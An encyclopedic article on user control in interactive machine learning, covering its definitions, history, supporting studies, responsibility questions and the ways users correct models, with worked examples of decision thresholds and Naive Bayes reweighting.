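# User control in human-in-the-loop machine learning: what it requires and how it is measured

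## Interactive machine learning and the meaning of user control

User control is a design principle for machine-learning systems that change when users correct, label or rate their output. Such a system should do what its user asks, without unwanted side effects, and let the user see and reverse the result. The principle belongs to interactive machine learning, a field of computing research on systems that update promptly after each input and show the user the result before the next one. Researchers have built such systems for classifying images, sorting email, making musical instruments, recommending films and organising large collections of text.

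### The loop and its vocabulary

Suppose a program files incoming email under Travel, Receipts or Advertising, and it puts a hotel's booking confirmation under Advertising. The user drags the message to Travel. The program uses this correction to update how it distinguishes the categories, so words such as "reservation" and "check-in" now count more towards Travel. The next morning, it files an airline's confirmation under Travel, as the user wanted, but it also mistakenly files a cruise company's sales brochure there. The user drags the brochure out, and the program updates again.

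In this example, the model is the component that takes in a message and gives out a category. The program set the model's rules from training data, here the messages already in folders; no programmer wrote them. A label is the answer given for a training example, such as "Travel". A feature is a property of the example that the model can use, such as the presence of the word "reservation". *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on how people experience these systems, illustrates the same terms with a program that estimates house prices. Its labels are past prices, and its features include lot size and the number of rooms.

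Both programs use supervised learning, meaning they learn from labeled examples. In unsupervised learning, the program groups unlabeled data by the similarities it finds. When the email user corrects a label, anyone can check whether the model would now file the hotel's message correctly, because the user and the model both work with labels. A user correcting an unsupervised model asks for a different grouping of the data, and it is harder to tell whether the model has complied because there are no correct labels to check against.

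### Topic models

A topic model is an unsupervised model that sorts documents into themes, each represented by a ranked list of words. Renner built one from 9,178 complaints that passengers sent to six US airlines on Twitter in February 2015, setting the number of topics to ten. The table lists the five highest-ranked words in each topic. The right-hand column is one reader's guess at the theme, because the model does not name the topics.

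| Topic | Highest-ranked words | Possible theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold, usairways, americanair, call, back | waiting on the phone |
| 2 | southwestair, virginamerica, ticket, united, amp | unclear |
| 3 | flight, usairways, delayed, hrs, hours | delays |
| 4 | united, bag, bags, luggage, lost | lost baggage |
| 5 | jetblue, http, time, united, email | unclear |
| 6 | americanair, usairways, people, weather, due | bad weather |
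| 7 | united, plane, gate, waiting, hour | waiting at the gate |
| 8 | usairways, americanair, make, problems, days | unclear |
| 9 | service, customer, united, usairways, worst | rude or poor service |
| 10 | flight, cancelled, southwestair, flightled, americanair | cancellations |

The word lists vary in quality. Topic 4 is clearly about baggage, and it had the best coherence score, while Topic 8 had the worst. Coherence measures how often a topic's words appear together in a reference text such as Wikipedia. The lists also include "flightled", which is not a word, and "amp" and "http", which are left over from web text.

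Latent Dirichlet allocation produces the lists. It ignores word order and treats every document as a mixture of topics. The algorithm assigns each word in each tweet to a topic, then passes over the whole collection repeatedly, redrawing the assignments one at a time. A word is more likely to go to a topic that already includes much of the same tweet and many occurrences of the same word elsewhere. After Renner ran 300 passes, "bag", "luggage" and "lost" had collected in one topic, since passengers tend to use them in the same complaints.

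One of the twelve people who worked with this topic model moved the airlines' names to the bottom of the word lists because they were not interested in which company had attracted which complaint. A single request of this kind is called a refinement. The new order suits that person's purpose, but nothing in the tweets makes it more correct than the old one. Refining one topic can also change another. If a user removes "united" from the baggage topic, the algorithm has to assign those occurrences to some other topic.

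### Where the term came from

The phrase "interactive machine learning" was in use by 2000, when Ware, Frank and colleagues made it the title of a University of Waikato working paper. Renner credits Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen with its first use, in 2003, while Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, make the narrower claim that the two introduced it to the human-computer interaction community. In the Waikato study, people constructed a classifier (a model that assigns things to categories) by hand in a two-dimensional visual display, with no help from a learning algorithm. People with no expertise in the subject often did well when a few attributes were enough to make good predictions, but standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted. The journal version, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), adds an artificial example in which a person with domain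 knowledge outperformed the automatic methods by a wide margin.

The Waikato experiments lacked a learner that responded to the user's input. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced one in Crayons, a tool for people who design camera-based interfaces and know little about image processing. The designer paints a few strokes on a picture to mark, say, skin and background. The program trains a classifier on those pixels and shows how it would divide the entire image. In the paper's example, the first classifier labeled too much of a hand as background, so the designer painted more skin where it had failed. The second found most of the hand but labeled some of the background as skin. One more correction completed the skin classifier.

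To make Crayons work, Fails and Olsen had to drop three assumptions of conventional machine learning: that features would be few and carefully chosen, that training data would be scarce, and that training time hardly mattered as long as it stayed within a few days. Crayons computed more than 150 features for each pixel because users could not be expected to know which ones would help. Twenty images could yield over a million training examples, though the usual number was nearer 100,000 because designers painted only the pixels that needed correcting. Training also had to be fast because a person was waiting for the result. A companion paper, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, reports that Fails and Olsen modified traditional learning algorithms to respond quickly enough for an interactive tool.

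The definition most often repeated since then comes from Amershi and colleagues, who describe the model updates as rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only a particular aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). They contrast this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists would say what was wrong with the grouping, for example that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists would then adjust the parameters and bring another grouping to the next meeting. The specialists eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

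"Focused" and "incremental" describe how a good system behaves, but a program can go through the whole cycle of input and update without being either. For example, the email sorter that learned to file hotel bookings also moved the cruise brochure. Whether a given system has these properties therefore has to be measured.

In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) describe the user as the main driver of the process, with control over the system's high-level behaviour, though not necessarily in every interaction. They compare the experience to pushing an object with high or variable inertia along a path, where one push may produce little or no movement and progress takes a series of pushes. This differs somewhat from the immediate response that Amershi and colleagues describe. It also means that one correction without visible effect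 is weak evidence that a user lacks control.

Users influence the model, but the model also influences users, whose intentions are not always settled before the loop begins. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who trained a program called Wekinator to recognise her bowing gestures and discovered while doing so that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Students who used the same program to build instruments sometimes changed their goals to match what it could learn.

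### Who directs the learning

"Human-in-the-loop machine learning" is the broader term for methods in which people take part in a model's learning. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, divide the field by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system controls it by selecting examples for a person to label, often those for which its predictions are least certain. An email sorter of this type would show its user a series of messages it could not classify confidently and have the user choose where each one belongs.

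In machine teaching, the person directs the learning. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a subject expert who acts as a teacher, breaking the problem into parts and guiding the model towards specific knowledge, without needing large datasets or much technical training. An email user might split Travel into bookings and itineraries and teach the sorter to recognise each. Interactive machine learning lies between the two, and Natarajan and colleagues describe its control as shared. The user decides which mistakes to correct and when, and the algorithm computes how each correction changes the model.

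Active learning can reach a target accuracy with fewer labels, but people do not always enjoy their part in it. Amershi and colleagues review an experiment by Cakmak and others in which volunteers taught a robot by example. The volunteers found the robot's constant questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. People preferred a version in which the robot asked questions only when its teacher invited them, and this version learned just as fast. Some said they liked having full control over the questions.

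Crayons had the opposite problem. It gave users no guidance about which pixels to label or when they had labeled enough. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from the university where Fails and Olsen built Crayons, reports on seven active-learning techniques meant to provide that guidance. A system can suggest examples and still leave the user free to ignore them, so the boundaries between these categories are less firm than their names imply.

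Directing what a system learns is also different from deciding what it does. Natarajan and colleagues compare a video service with a program that assists physicians. A viewer who flags unsuitable videos affects what the service learns, but the service still picks the next video. The program may point out that a patient with diabetes should perhaps not take oral steroids, and the physician then decides. Natarajan and colleagues object to using "human-in-the-loop" for both. They reserve the term for the first arrangement, in which the AI is in charge, and call the second "AI-in-the-loop".

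Wilson, Swana and colleagues go further in *Humanwashing* (2026), arguing that the word "loop" usually misleads because most deployed decision systems contain nothing that returns to its starting point. They make an exception for interactive machine learning, where the loop is real, but add that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". This seems right, since a message sorter could learn from every correction its user makes and still delete a message before anyone has read it. They also claim that interactive systems are nowhere near use in consequential settings, but this depends heavily on what counts as "consequential". In 2014, Amershi and colleagues were already citing recommendations from Amazon, Netflix and Pandora as familiar examples of interactive machine learning.

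### What "control" refers to

Even within the learning loop, writers use "control" to mean having a way to give input, the input having its intended effect, or feeling in charge. One can be present without the others. A button marked "Not advertising" lets the email user give input, but the next hotel confirmation may still not reach Travel, and a user who never checks may feel in charge whether or not it does. Renner cites research in which controls whose effects were hard to verify raised satisfaction whether or not they worked. A placebo control is one that has no effect, whatever its user believes.

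According to Renner, earlier research mostly examined whether users could give input and by what mechanism, which leaves out how the model responds. If someone tells the house-price program to disregard lot size, the updated model may still give it some weight, because dropping it entirely would make the predictions much worse, or it may start to rely on other features that the user never mentioned. Renner therefore adds two dimensions of control, adherence (how closely the updated model matches the request) and instability (how much else changes).

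Other literatures define control differently, and there is no single agreed definition. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) borrows one from user-experience design: the degree to which users can direct, influence or override a system's actions to achieve their goals. On its scale, a person has "full control" if they can remove or alter whatever the AI contributes. That standard is reasonable for a shared painting, but less so for the email sorter. Someone who can always move a misfiled message would have full control, even if the sorter never learned from the corrections and they had to move the same kind of message out of the same wrong folder every day.

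*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) observes that researchers often conflate control with agency. It defines agency as forming an intention and control as having the practical means to carry it out. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), on conversations with language models, adds that a user who has the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not necessarily control the action the AI carries out.

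The working definition of user control is therefore the user's ability to change what the system has learned in the intended direction, see that it changed, and reverse the change. An input box alone does not meet this definition, and neither does the daily dragging of messages. Felt control, the user's own sense of being in charge, is treated as a separate quantity so that it can be compared with the user's actual effect on the system. The phrase "in the intended direction" is hard to apply when users revise their intentions as they work, as Wekinator's students did. For such users, a test of control has to specify when the intention is recorded.

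## Why control became a design principle

The idea that users should be in charge of software is older than interactive machine learning. Ben Shneiderman published a list of rules for interface designers in 1985 and has revised it over several editions of his textbook. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) includes a rule to make actions easy to reverse, because people who know they can undo a mistake worry less and explore more. Another rule is to "keep users in control". Shneiderman and colleagues write that experienced users want "the sense that they are in charge of the interface" and dislike changes in familiar behaviour. An older wording of this rule, "Support internal locus of control", appears in a page of university course notes, *Golden Rules of Interface Design* (1999). Psychologists use "internal locus of control" for a person's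 belief that outcomes depend on their own actions, so both wordings are at least partly about how users feel.

The rules suited a style of software Shneiderman had named "direct manipulation" in 1982. The user points at a visible object, acts on it and sees the result within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed the films that were too long, and moving it back restored them. Shneiderman described such actions as rapid, incremental and reversible. Amershi and colleagues' later definition of interactive machine learning kept "rapid" and "incremental" but did not mention reversing an update.

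### The debate over software agents

In two public debates in 1997, Shneiderman defended direct manipulation against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents (programs that learn a person's habits and act for them). *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. Her group's Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods. Owners gave up control of the haggling but still set its limits. For example, an owner could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months.

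Shneiderman replied that people can take responsibility for using software only if they can predict what it will do. He also doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice. In a plot of 4,700 young offenders' cases, he and his colleagues had seen odd lines that looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests that police in one county had made on a single day.

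Shneiderman and Maes each accepted part of the other's argument. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, accepting algorithms that adapt out of sight as long as the interface stays predictable. A car's engine adjusts itself to the temperature, for example, but pressing the accelerator still makes the car go. Maes agreed that users must understand their agents and be able to bypass them, but said she worked on problems where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. She thought they disagreed partly because Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for people who used the web a few hours a week.

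### When a system should act, ask or wait

Two years later, Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a way to combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles for systems in which either the user or the software can take the next step. He illustrated them with LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week, because a vague but correct answer saves the user from undoing a wrong one.

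Horvitz's rule for choosing what to do comes from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the calendar, given the text of the message. The expected utility of opening it is

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

where each *u* is the value of that outcome to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Waiting and asking have formulas of the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest expected utility. Horvitz gives no values for the utilities, so the ones in this table are made up.

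| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if unwanted | EU at *p* = 0.1 | EU at *p* = 0.6 | EU at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.76 | **0.94** |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | **0.86** | 0.89 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1.0 | **0.93** | 0.58 | 0.37 |

If the system could only act or wait, it would switch between them where their expected utilities are equal:

*p*\* = [u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] ÷ {[u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted)]}

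The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted interruption. The denominator is that harm plus the benefit of acting when the user wants help. With the numbers in the table, *p*\* is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46.

Adding the option to ask replaces this threshold with two others. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7*p* = 0.8 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1*p* = 0.4 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8. The system therefore waits below 0.25, acts above 0.8, and asks in between. An unwanted calendar does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering its utility from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the threshold for acting to 0.875, if a question is no more disruptive than before.

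LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, which gave them control over how readily it stepped in. They had less control over *p*. LookOut began with about 1,000 example messages and added more based on what users did. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. A user who read a newsletter and then checked a dentist's appointment would have added a misleading example. Such examples could change when the program interrupted, even if the user never moved the thresholds.

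### How learning systems strain the rules

Shneiderman's compromise with Maes assumed that a program could adapt without changing what the user sees. An engine can, but an email sorter adapts by filing messages differently, which the user does see. FilmFinder's sliders acted on films visible on the screen, whereas a sorter's model may consist of thousands of numerical weights, which the user can affect only by correcting the sorter's output. Amershi and colleagues conclude that many learning systems violate two established design principles: people should be able to understand how a system works and see how to get what they want from it.

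Actions are also harder to reverse, because dragging a message back to its old folder does not necessarily return the model to its previous state. Amershi and others added an undo function and a history of earlier models to CueFlik, a program that people train to recognise types of image. One participant said that working without these tools felt "a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". Participants took more actions when they had the tools but ended up with better models in the same amount of time.

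Learning algorithms also rely on assumptions about people, and people often violate them. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing it with the mouse. The researchers told them they could not direct the robot's next action, but people still rewarded objects they wanted it to use, such as an empty bowl it was about to pick up. When the researchers changed the algorithm to treat these rewards as guidance, the robot learned significantly better.

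Thomaz and Breazeal also noticed that people gave more rewards than punishments. Knox and Stone confirmed this and found that it could make a learner avoid the goal its teacher had in mind. In one of their tasks, people taught a simulated frog to reach water. Reaching the water ended the task and the rewards, so an algorithm that maximised its total reward could do better by staying away. The teachers could give input, and the algorithm used it exactly as its designers had specified, but the frog did the opposite of what the teachers wanted.

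### Better models

One reason to give users control is that they may have knowledge the algorithm lacks. The evidence for this is good in some settings. Amershi and colleagues report that users of EnsembleMatrix, a tool for combining several classifiers by hand, took one hour-long session to match the best published combinations on the same data. Some of those users were new to machine learning. In another study, Kulesza and others let people ask why a text classifier had made a prediction and then adjust the importance of individual words. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words, and they could not see why changing one word's importance affected predictions about apparently unrelated messages.

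The robot experiment in which teachers complained about constant questions shows that leaving everything to the user can produce worse models. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Each person taught four concepts, each to a different version of the robot. One version never asked questions, and another asked after every labelled example. A third asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing or when few useful examples were left. The fourth asked only when the teacher invited it to.

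When the robot, Simon, asked no questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught it exactly the right concept. There were 552 possible arrangements, and people lost track of which kinds they had covered. The versions that asked questions all did significantly better, with no significant difference among them. Teachers also overestimated what the silent version had learned, which made them likely to stop too soon. With the other versions, they kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time.

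Teachers felt less in control when the robot asked questions constantly. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon, the robot, did), the version that asked after every example scored 4.46 on average, significantly closer to the robot's end than any other version. People still rated it more enjoyable than the silent robot. Cakmak and colleagues had not expected teachers to answer a larger share of its questions than of those from the versions that asked less often, but they did. When participants chose between the two versions that asked occasionally, a third preferred the one that decided for itself when to ask.

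In these comparisons, everyone taught the silent robot first, and each version of the robot always came with the same concept, so practice and the difficulty of the concepts could explain some of the differences. The finding that people value questions but want to decide when to take them is plausible, but confirming it requires a design that separates the effect of the robot's version from those of practice and concept difficulty.

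### Acceptance

A good model is little use if people won't rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's tendency to reject an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accurate predictions.

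The researchers randomly varied what people could do with the model. One group had to use either all of the model's forecasts unchanged or none of them. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. The rest saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Across the experiments, people were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, which made their own forecasts more accurate. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. Being able to make changes also made people more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did.

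This is strong evidence that control increases acceptance, but not that users improve algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse. They argue that small adjustments do less damage than ignoring the algorithm. Participants also couldn't change what the model had learned, so correcting its forecast for one student had no effect on its forecast for the next. If a slight adjustment satisfies people almost as well as a large one, a designer who cares only about acceptance has little reason to offer more, and might even be tempted to offer a placebo control.

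Du, Plaisant, Shneiderman and colleagues tested more extensive controls in *Finding Similar People to Guide Life Choices* (2017). Their program PeerFinder searches a database for people who resemble a given person, so that a student, for instance, can see how similar students fared. Eighteen university students used three versions to find matches for an imaginary friend, a computer-science PhD student who needed advice on her academic plans. The baseline version returned a list of record numbers and offered no controls. The simple version let users switch each criterion on or off and showed a summary of the results. The complex version also let them set the weight of each criterion, choose how close a match had to be, and inspect individual records.

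| Version | Confidence in the results (1–7) | Minutes spent | Changes to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 0.65 | none possible |
| Simple | 4.11 | 6.16 | 16.39 |
| Complex | 5.89 | 16.03 | 34.17 |

Sixteen of the 18 participants preferred the complex version, although they found it the hardest to use. It is difficult to say how much of this preference was due to control, because each more complex version also gave users more information about the results. A version with full information and no controls would have helped to separate the two. Users' higher confidence may not have been justified. No one has established a correct list of similar people, so Du and colleagues could not check whether the extra 15 minutes had produced better matches.

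### Autonomy

Because there is no correct list of similar people, accuracy is not the only reason to give users control. Before building PeerFinder, Du and colleagues interviewed 13 potential users about what makes two people similar. A woman in computer science wanted the search to ignore gender because there were so few women in her field. A physician said that gender mattered when comparing patients with breast cancer but not those with diabetes. Similarity depends on what the comparison is for, and when the choice concerns someone's own life, that person has a strong claim to make it.

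This is an argument from autonomy, meaning a person's authority over their own aims. It also applies to the reader who moved the airlines' names down the topic model's word lists. An algorithm that correctly guessed this preference would have saved the reader some work, but the reader would still have had the right to overrule it.

Experiments can show that people like having control, which is relevant to the argument from autonomy but does not prove it. Amershi and colleagues report a study of a film website that let users respond to a recommendation with requests such as "like this, but less violent". Of the participants, 89 percent liked the feature and 79 percent wanted to keep it. Someone could accept these figures and still argue that users were no better off. The argument from autonomy is that what counts as a good recommendation is partly up to the user. This argument is weaker when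 the output affects other people, because a recruiter's preferences do not determine which applicants deserve an interview.

### Responsibility

Effects on other people raise the question of who is responsible for them. Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue in his debate with Maes, and his example was his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. While they were speaking, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used it to photograph the event, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. According to their article, Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself, for not explaining the camera; Wexelblat, for using it; and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. Maes said that people should take responsibility for their agents but did not see why the problem was specific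 to agents.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. Their paper grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Neither condition requires someone to steer the system from moment to moment, so the kind of delegation Maes wanted can satisfy both.

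Suppose a clinic uses a sorter to separate urgent messages from routine ones, and the sorter learns from nurses' corrections. Over several months, the nurses move hundreds of prescription renewals to Routine because a renewal can usually wait. The sorter learns only that messages with the word "renewal" belong in Routine. Then a patient asks for a renewal and mentions chest pain, and the sorter files the message under Routine. Every correction was right, but the sorter fails the tracking condition because it does not account for the chest pain, which would have changed the nurses' decision.

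Tracing is harder still. The developer never saw the corrections, no single nurse made more than a few of them, and the manager approved the sorter when it used an earlier version of the model. The condition can still be met if the manager knew that the model would change, assigned someone to test the updates, and kept a record of which corrections went into each one. Tracking and tracing can therefore be applied to a system that keeps learning, but only if someone applies them to every version of the model, not just the one the clinic bought. The nurses should not be held responsible merely because they could make corrections. Unless they could see what those corrections had done, holding them responsible would shift the blame onto the people who knew least about the model.

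Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. A hiring program could create one by learning from recruiters' choices when the recruiters mostly look at applicants it has already ranked highly.

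Neither article applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports an amendment that postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, the articles will not guarantee user control in the sense of being able to change what a system has learned. Article 14 lets an overseer reject an output, and Article 15(4) treats learning from use mainly as a source of risk, so a hiring system that complied with both could still produce the same bad ranking every day, even if a recruiter overruled it each time.

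### The case for less control

Control takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it is not worth it. Amershi and colleagues cite research by Blackwell suggesting that people put time into a complex task only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort. Sixteen minutes with PeerFinder may be worthwhile for someone planning a degree, but hardly anyone would spend that long choosing a film. Maes said that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and let an agent suggest something, and that she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface. The best reply is that users can control what they delegate, as Kasbah's sellers did when they set a minimum price and left the bargaining to the agent.

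Lack of expertise is a more serious objection, since users can make a model worse. One response is to limit what they can change. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people whose adjustments were restricted were about as satisfied as those who could change forecasts freely, and they performed better in the long run. Another response is to ask users about things they do understand. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, a tool that displays a classifier's mistakes in a grid, lets users choose which kinds they want fewer of, and works out the necessary changes. People with no background in machine learning could use it quickly and effectively, presumably because they knew which mistakes mattered to them even if they didn't know how to prevent them. A third response is to teach users how the system works. In a study of a music recommender, participants responded well to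 a 15-minute tutorial, and those who learned more about the system while using it were more satisfied with its recommendations.

Attention is limited too, and each request for input interrupts whatever else the user is doing. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long message than with a short one before LookOut offered to help, so he made the delay depend on the message's length. An unfamiliar control may be worse than none in an emergency. Shneiderman noted that operators of aircraft and nuclear plants tend to switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do, even if it could have helped them. He took this as a reason to make automation more predictable, but it is also a reason to keep its behaviour the same from one emergency to the next.

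Settings that users choose once, such as LookOut's thresholds, take less attention than approving every action. But if the system learns, users have to check now and then that their settings still have the same effect, and they can do that only if the system shows them what has changed.

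## What users can correct and what they must see to correct it

Users can correct a learning system by changing a label, telling it which features matter, fixing its explanation of a prediction, or editing its weights and rules. These corrections differ in how directly they change the model. A user who relabels an email leaves the algorithm to infer why the old label was wrong, but can specify the reason by editing a rule instead. More direct corrections also demand more of users, who must see and understand a rule before they can edit it.

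### Labels and words

Relabelling an email is a form of instance-level feedback, which corrects or confirms one output. The learner adds the email to its training data under the new label and recalculates the model. Users need to see only the email and its folder, but they cannot give a reason for the change. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) imagine a user, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's messages about hockey in a sports folder and his other messages elsewhere. When she moves a hockey message to the sports folder, her correction doesn't indicate whether she moved it because of its topic or its sender. More examples would resolve the ambiguity, but Bob may not send enough before the hockey season ends.

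With feature-level feedback, users tell the model what to rely on. Alice could tell the program that "hockey" is a sports word, and it would give the word more weight in every message. But if the program treats each word as separate evidence, she cannot tell it to count "hockey" only when Bob is the sender. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, point out that this kind of control also depends on attributes people can interpret, such as price or genre, and that such attributes are hard to find for images.

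Naive Bayes, the method Kulesza and colleagues used, shows how relabelling a message and reweighting a word can change the same prediction by different routes. For each folder *c*, the program multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by a probability for each word in the new message:

score(*c*) = Pr(*c*) × Pr(*w*₁ | *c*) × Pr(*w*₂ | *c*) × …

The folder with the highest score wins. The probability of each word is

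Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) ÷ (sum of *p* for all words + sum of *F* for all words)

where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term *p*, usually 1, stops a word that has never occurred in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero. It acts like extra, imaginary occurrences of the word, so a user who raises *p* makes the word stronger evidence for that folder.

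Suppose an email sorter uses ten words, which occur a total of ten times in its four Travel messages and 30 times in its six Advertising messages. "Hotel" occurs once in Travel and seven times in Advertising, while "reservation" occurs once in each. The sorter puts a new booking confirmation that contains each word once under Advertising. The user can either move it to Travel or raise *p* for "reservation" in Travel from 1 to 6.

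| | Before | After relabelling the message | After reweighting "reservation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel's share of messages | 4/10 | 5/11 | 4/10 |
| Probability of "hotel" in Travel | 2/20 | 3/22 | 2/25 |
| Probability of "reservation" in Travel | 2/20 | 3/22 | 7/25 |
| Travel score | 0.0040 | 0.0085 | 0.0090 |
| Advertising score | 0.0060 | 0.0055 | 0.0060 |
| Probability that the message is Travel | 40% | 61% | 60% |

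Both corrections work and have almost the same effect on this message, so a user who looked only at this message would miss their different effects on others. If a hotel sends a sales message that contains "hotel" but not "reservation", the original sorter gives it a 25 percent probability of being Travel. Relabelling the confirmation raises that to 36 percent, because "hotel" counts more towards Travel. Reweighting "reservation" instead lowers it to 21 percent, because the other words make up a smaller share of Travel.

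### What users need to know about the system

Changing the weight of a word is useful only to someone who knows the program counts words. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether teaching people how a system works helps them correct it. Amershi and colleagues cite this experiment for its 15-minute tutorial. The music recommender, AuPair, built a radio station around an artist. Listeners could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, ask for more "garage rock", or exclude a decade.

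All 62 participants learned how to use AuPair, and 30 of them spent another 15 minutes learning how it chose songs, including that it compares artists by the words people use to describe them. Everyone then used it at home for five days. Before and after, they answered six questions about which action would best achieve a given goal. Each answer counted as +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so scores ranged from −24 to 24. The score was meant to measure the accuracy of each person's mental model, the understanding they use to predict what a system will do.

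The people with the extra tutorial scored significantly higher on both occasions. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so people did not learn how AuPair worked from five days of use. Those without the extra tutorial still became more confident that they understood it, going from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The link between understanding and control was weaker. How well people understood AuPair did not predict how satisfied they were with its playlists. People whose understanding improved more during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7 percent of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Only the listener can judge a personal playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues had no independent measure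 of whether people who understood AuPair controlled it better.

A person gave the AuPair tutorials, which is impractical for most software. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied what written explanations would need to contain. They distinguished soundness (everything in the explanation is true of the system) from completeness (the explanation covers the whole system). Seventeen people received up to eight song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs with 100 decision trees, but the least sound explanations described it as one rule about a single feature, such as loudness.

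In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, three of the four highest scores for understanding came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete, although the researchers had expected a medium amount of detail to work best. People who received complete but oversimplified explanations gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and one of them could not see why loudness kept coming up. These results are only suggestive, since each group had four or five people. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Such a user might spend time trying to correct something that is not in the model.

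### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues used these findings in their 2015 program, EluciDebug, which sorts messages into folders. They call its method explanatory debugging, in which the program explains its predictions and users correct it by changing the explanation. They say the explanation should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. They also require that users be able to reverse their changes, and that the program always act on those changes and show their effects, however small.

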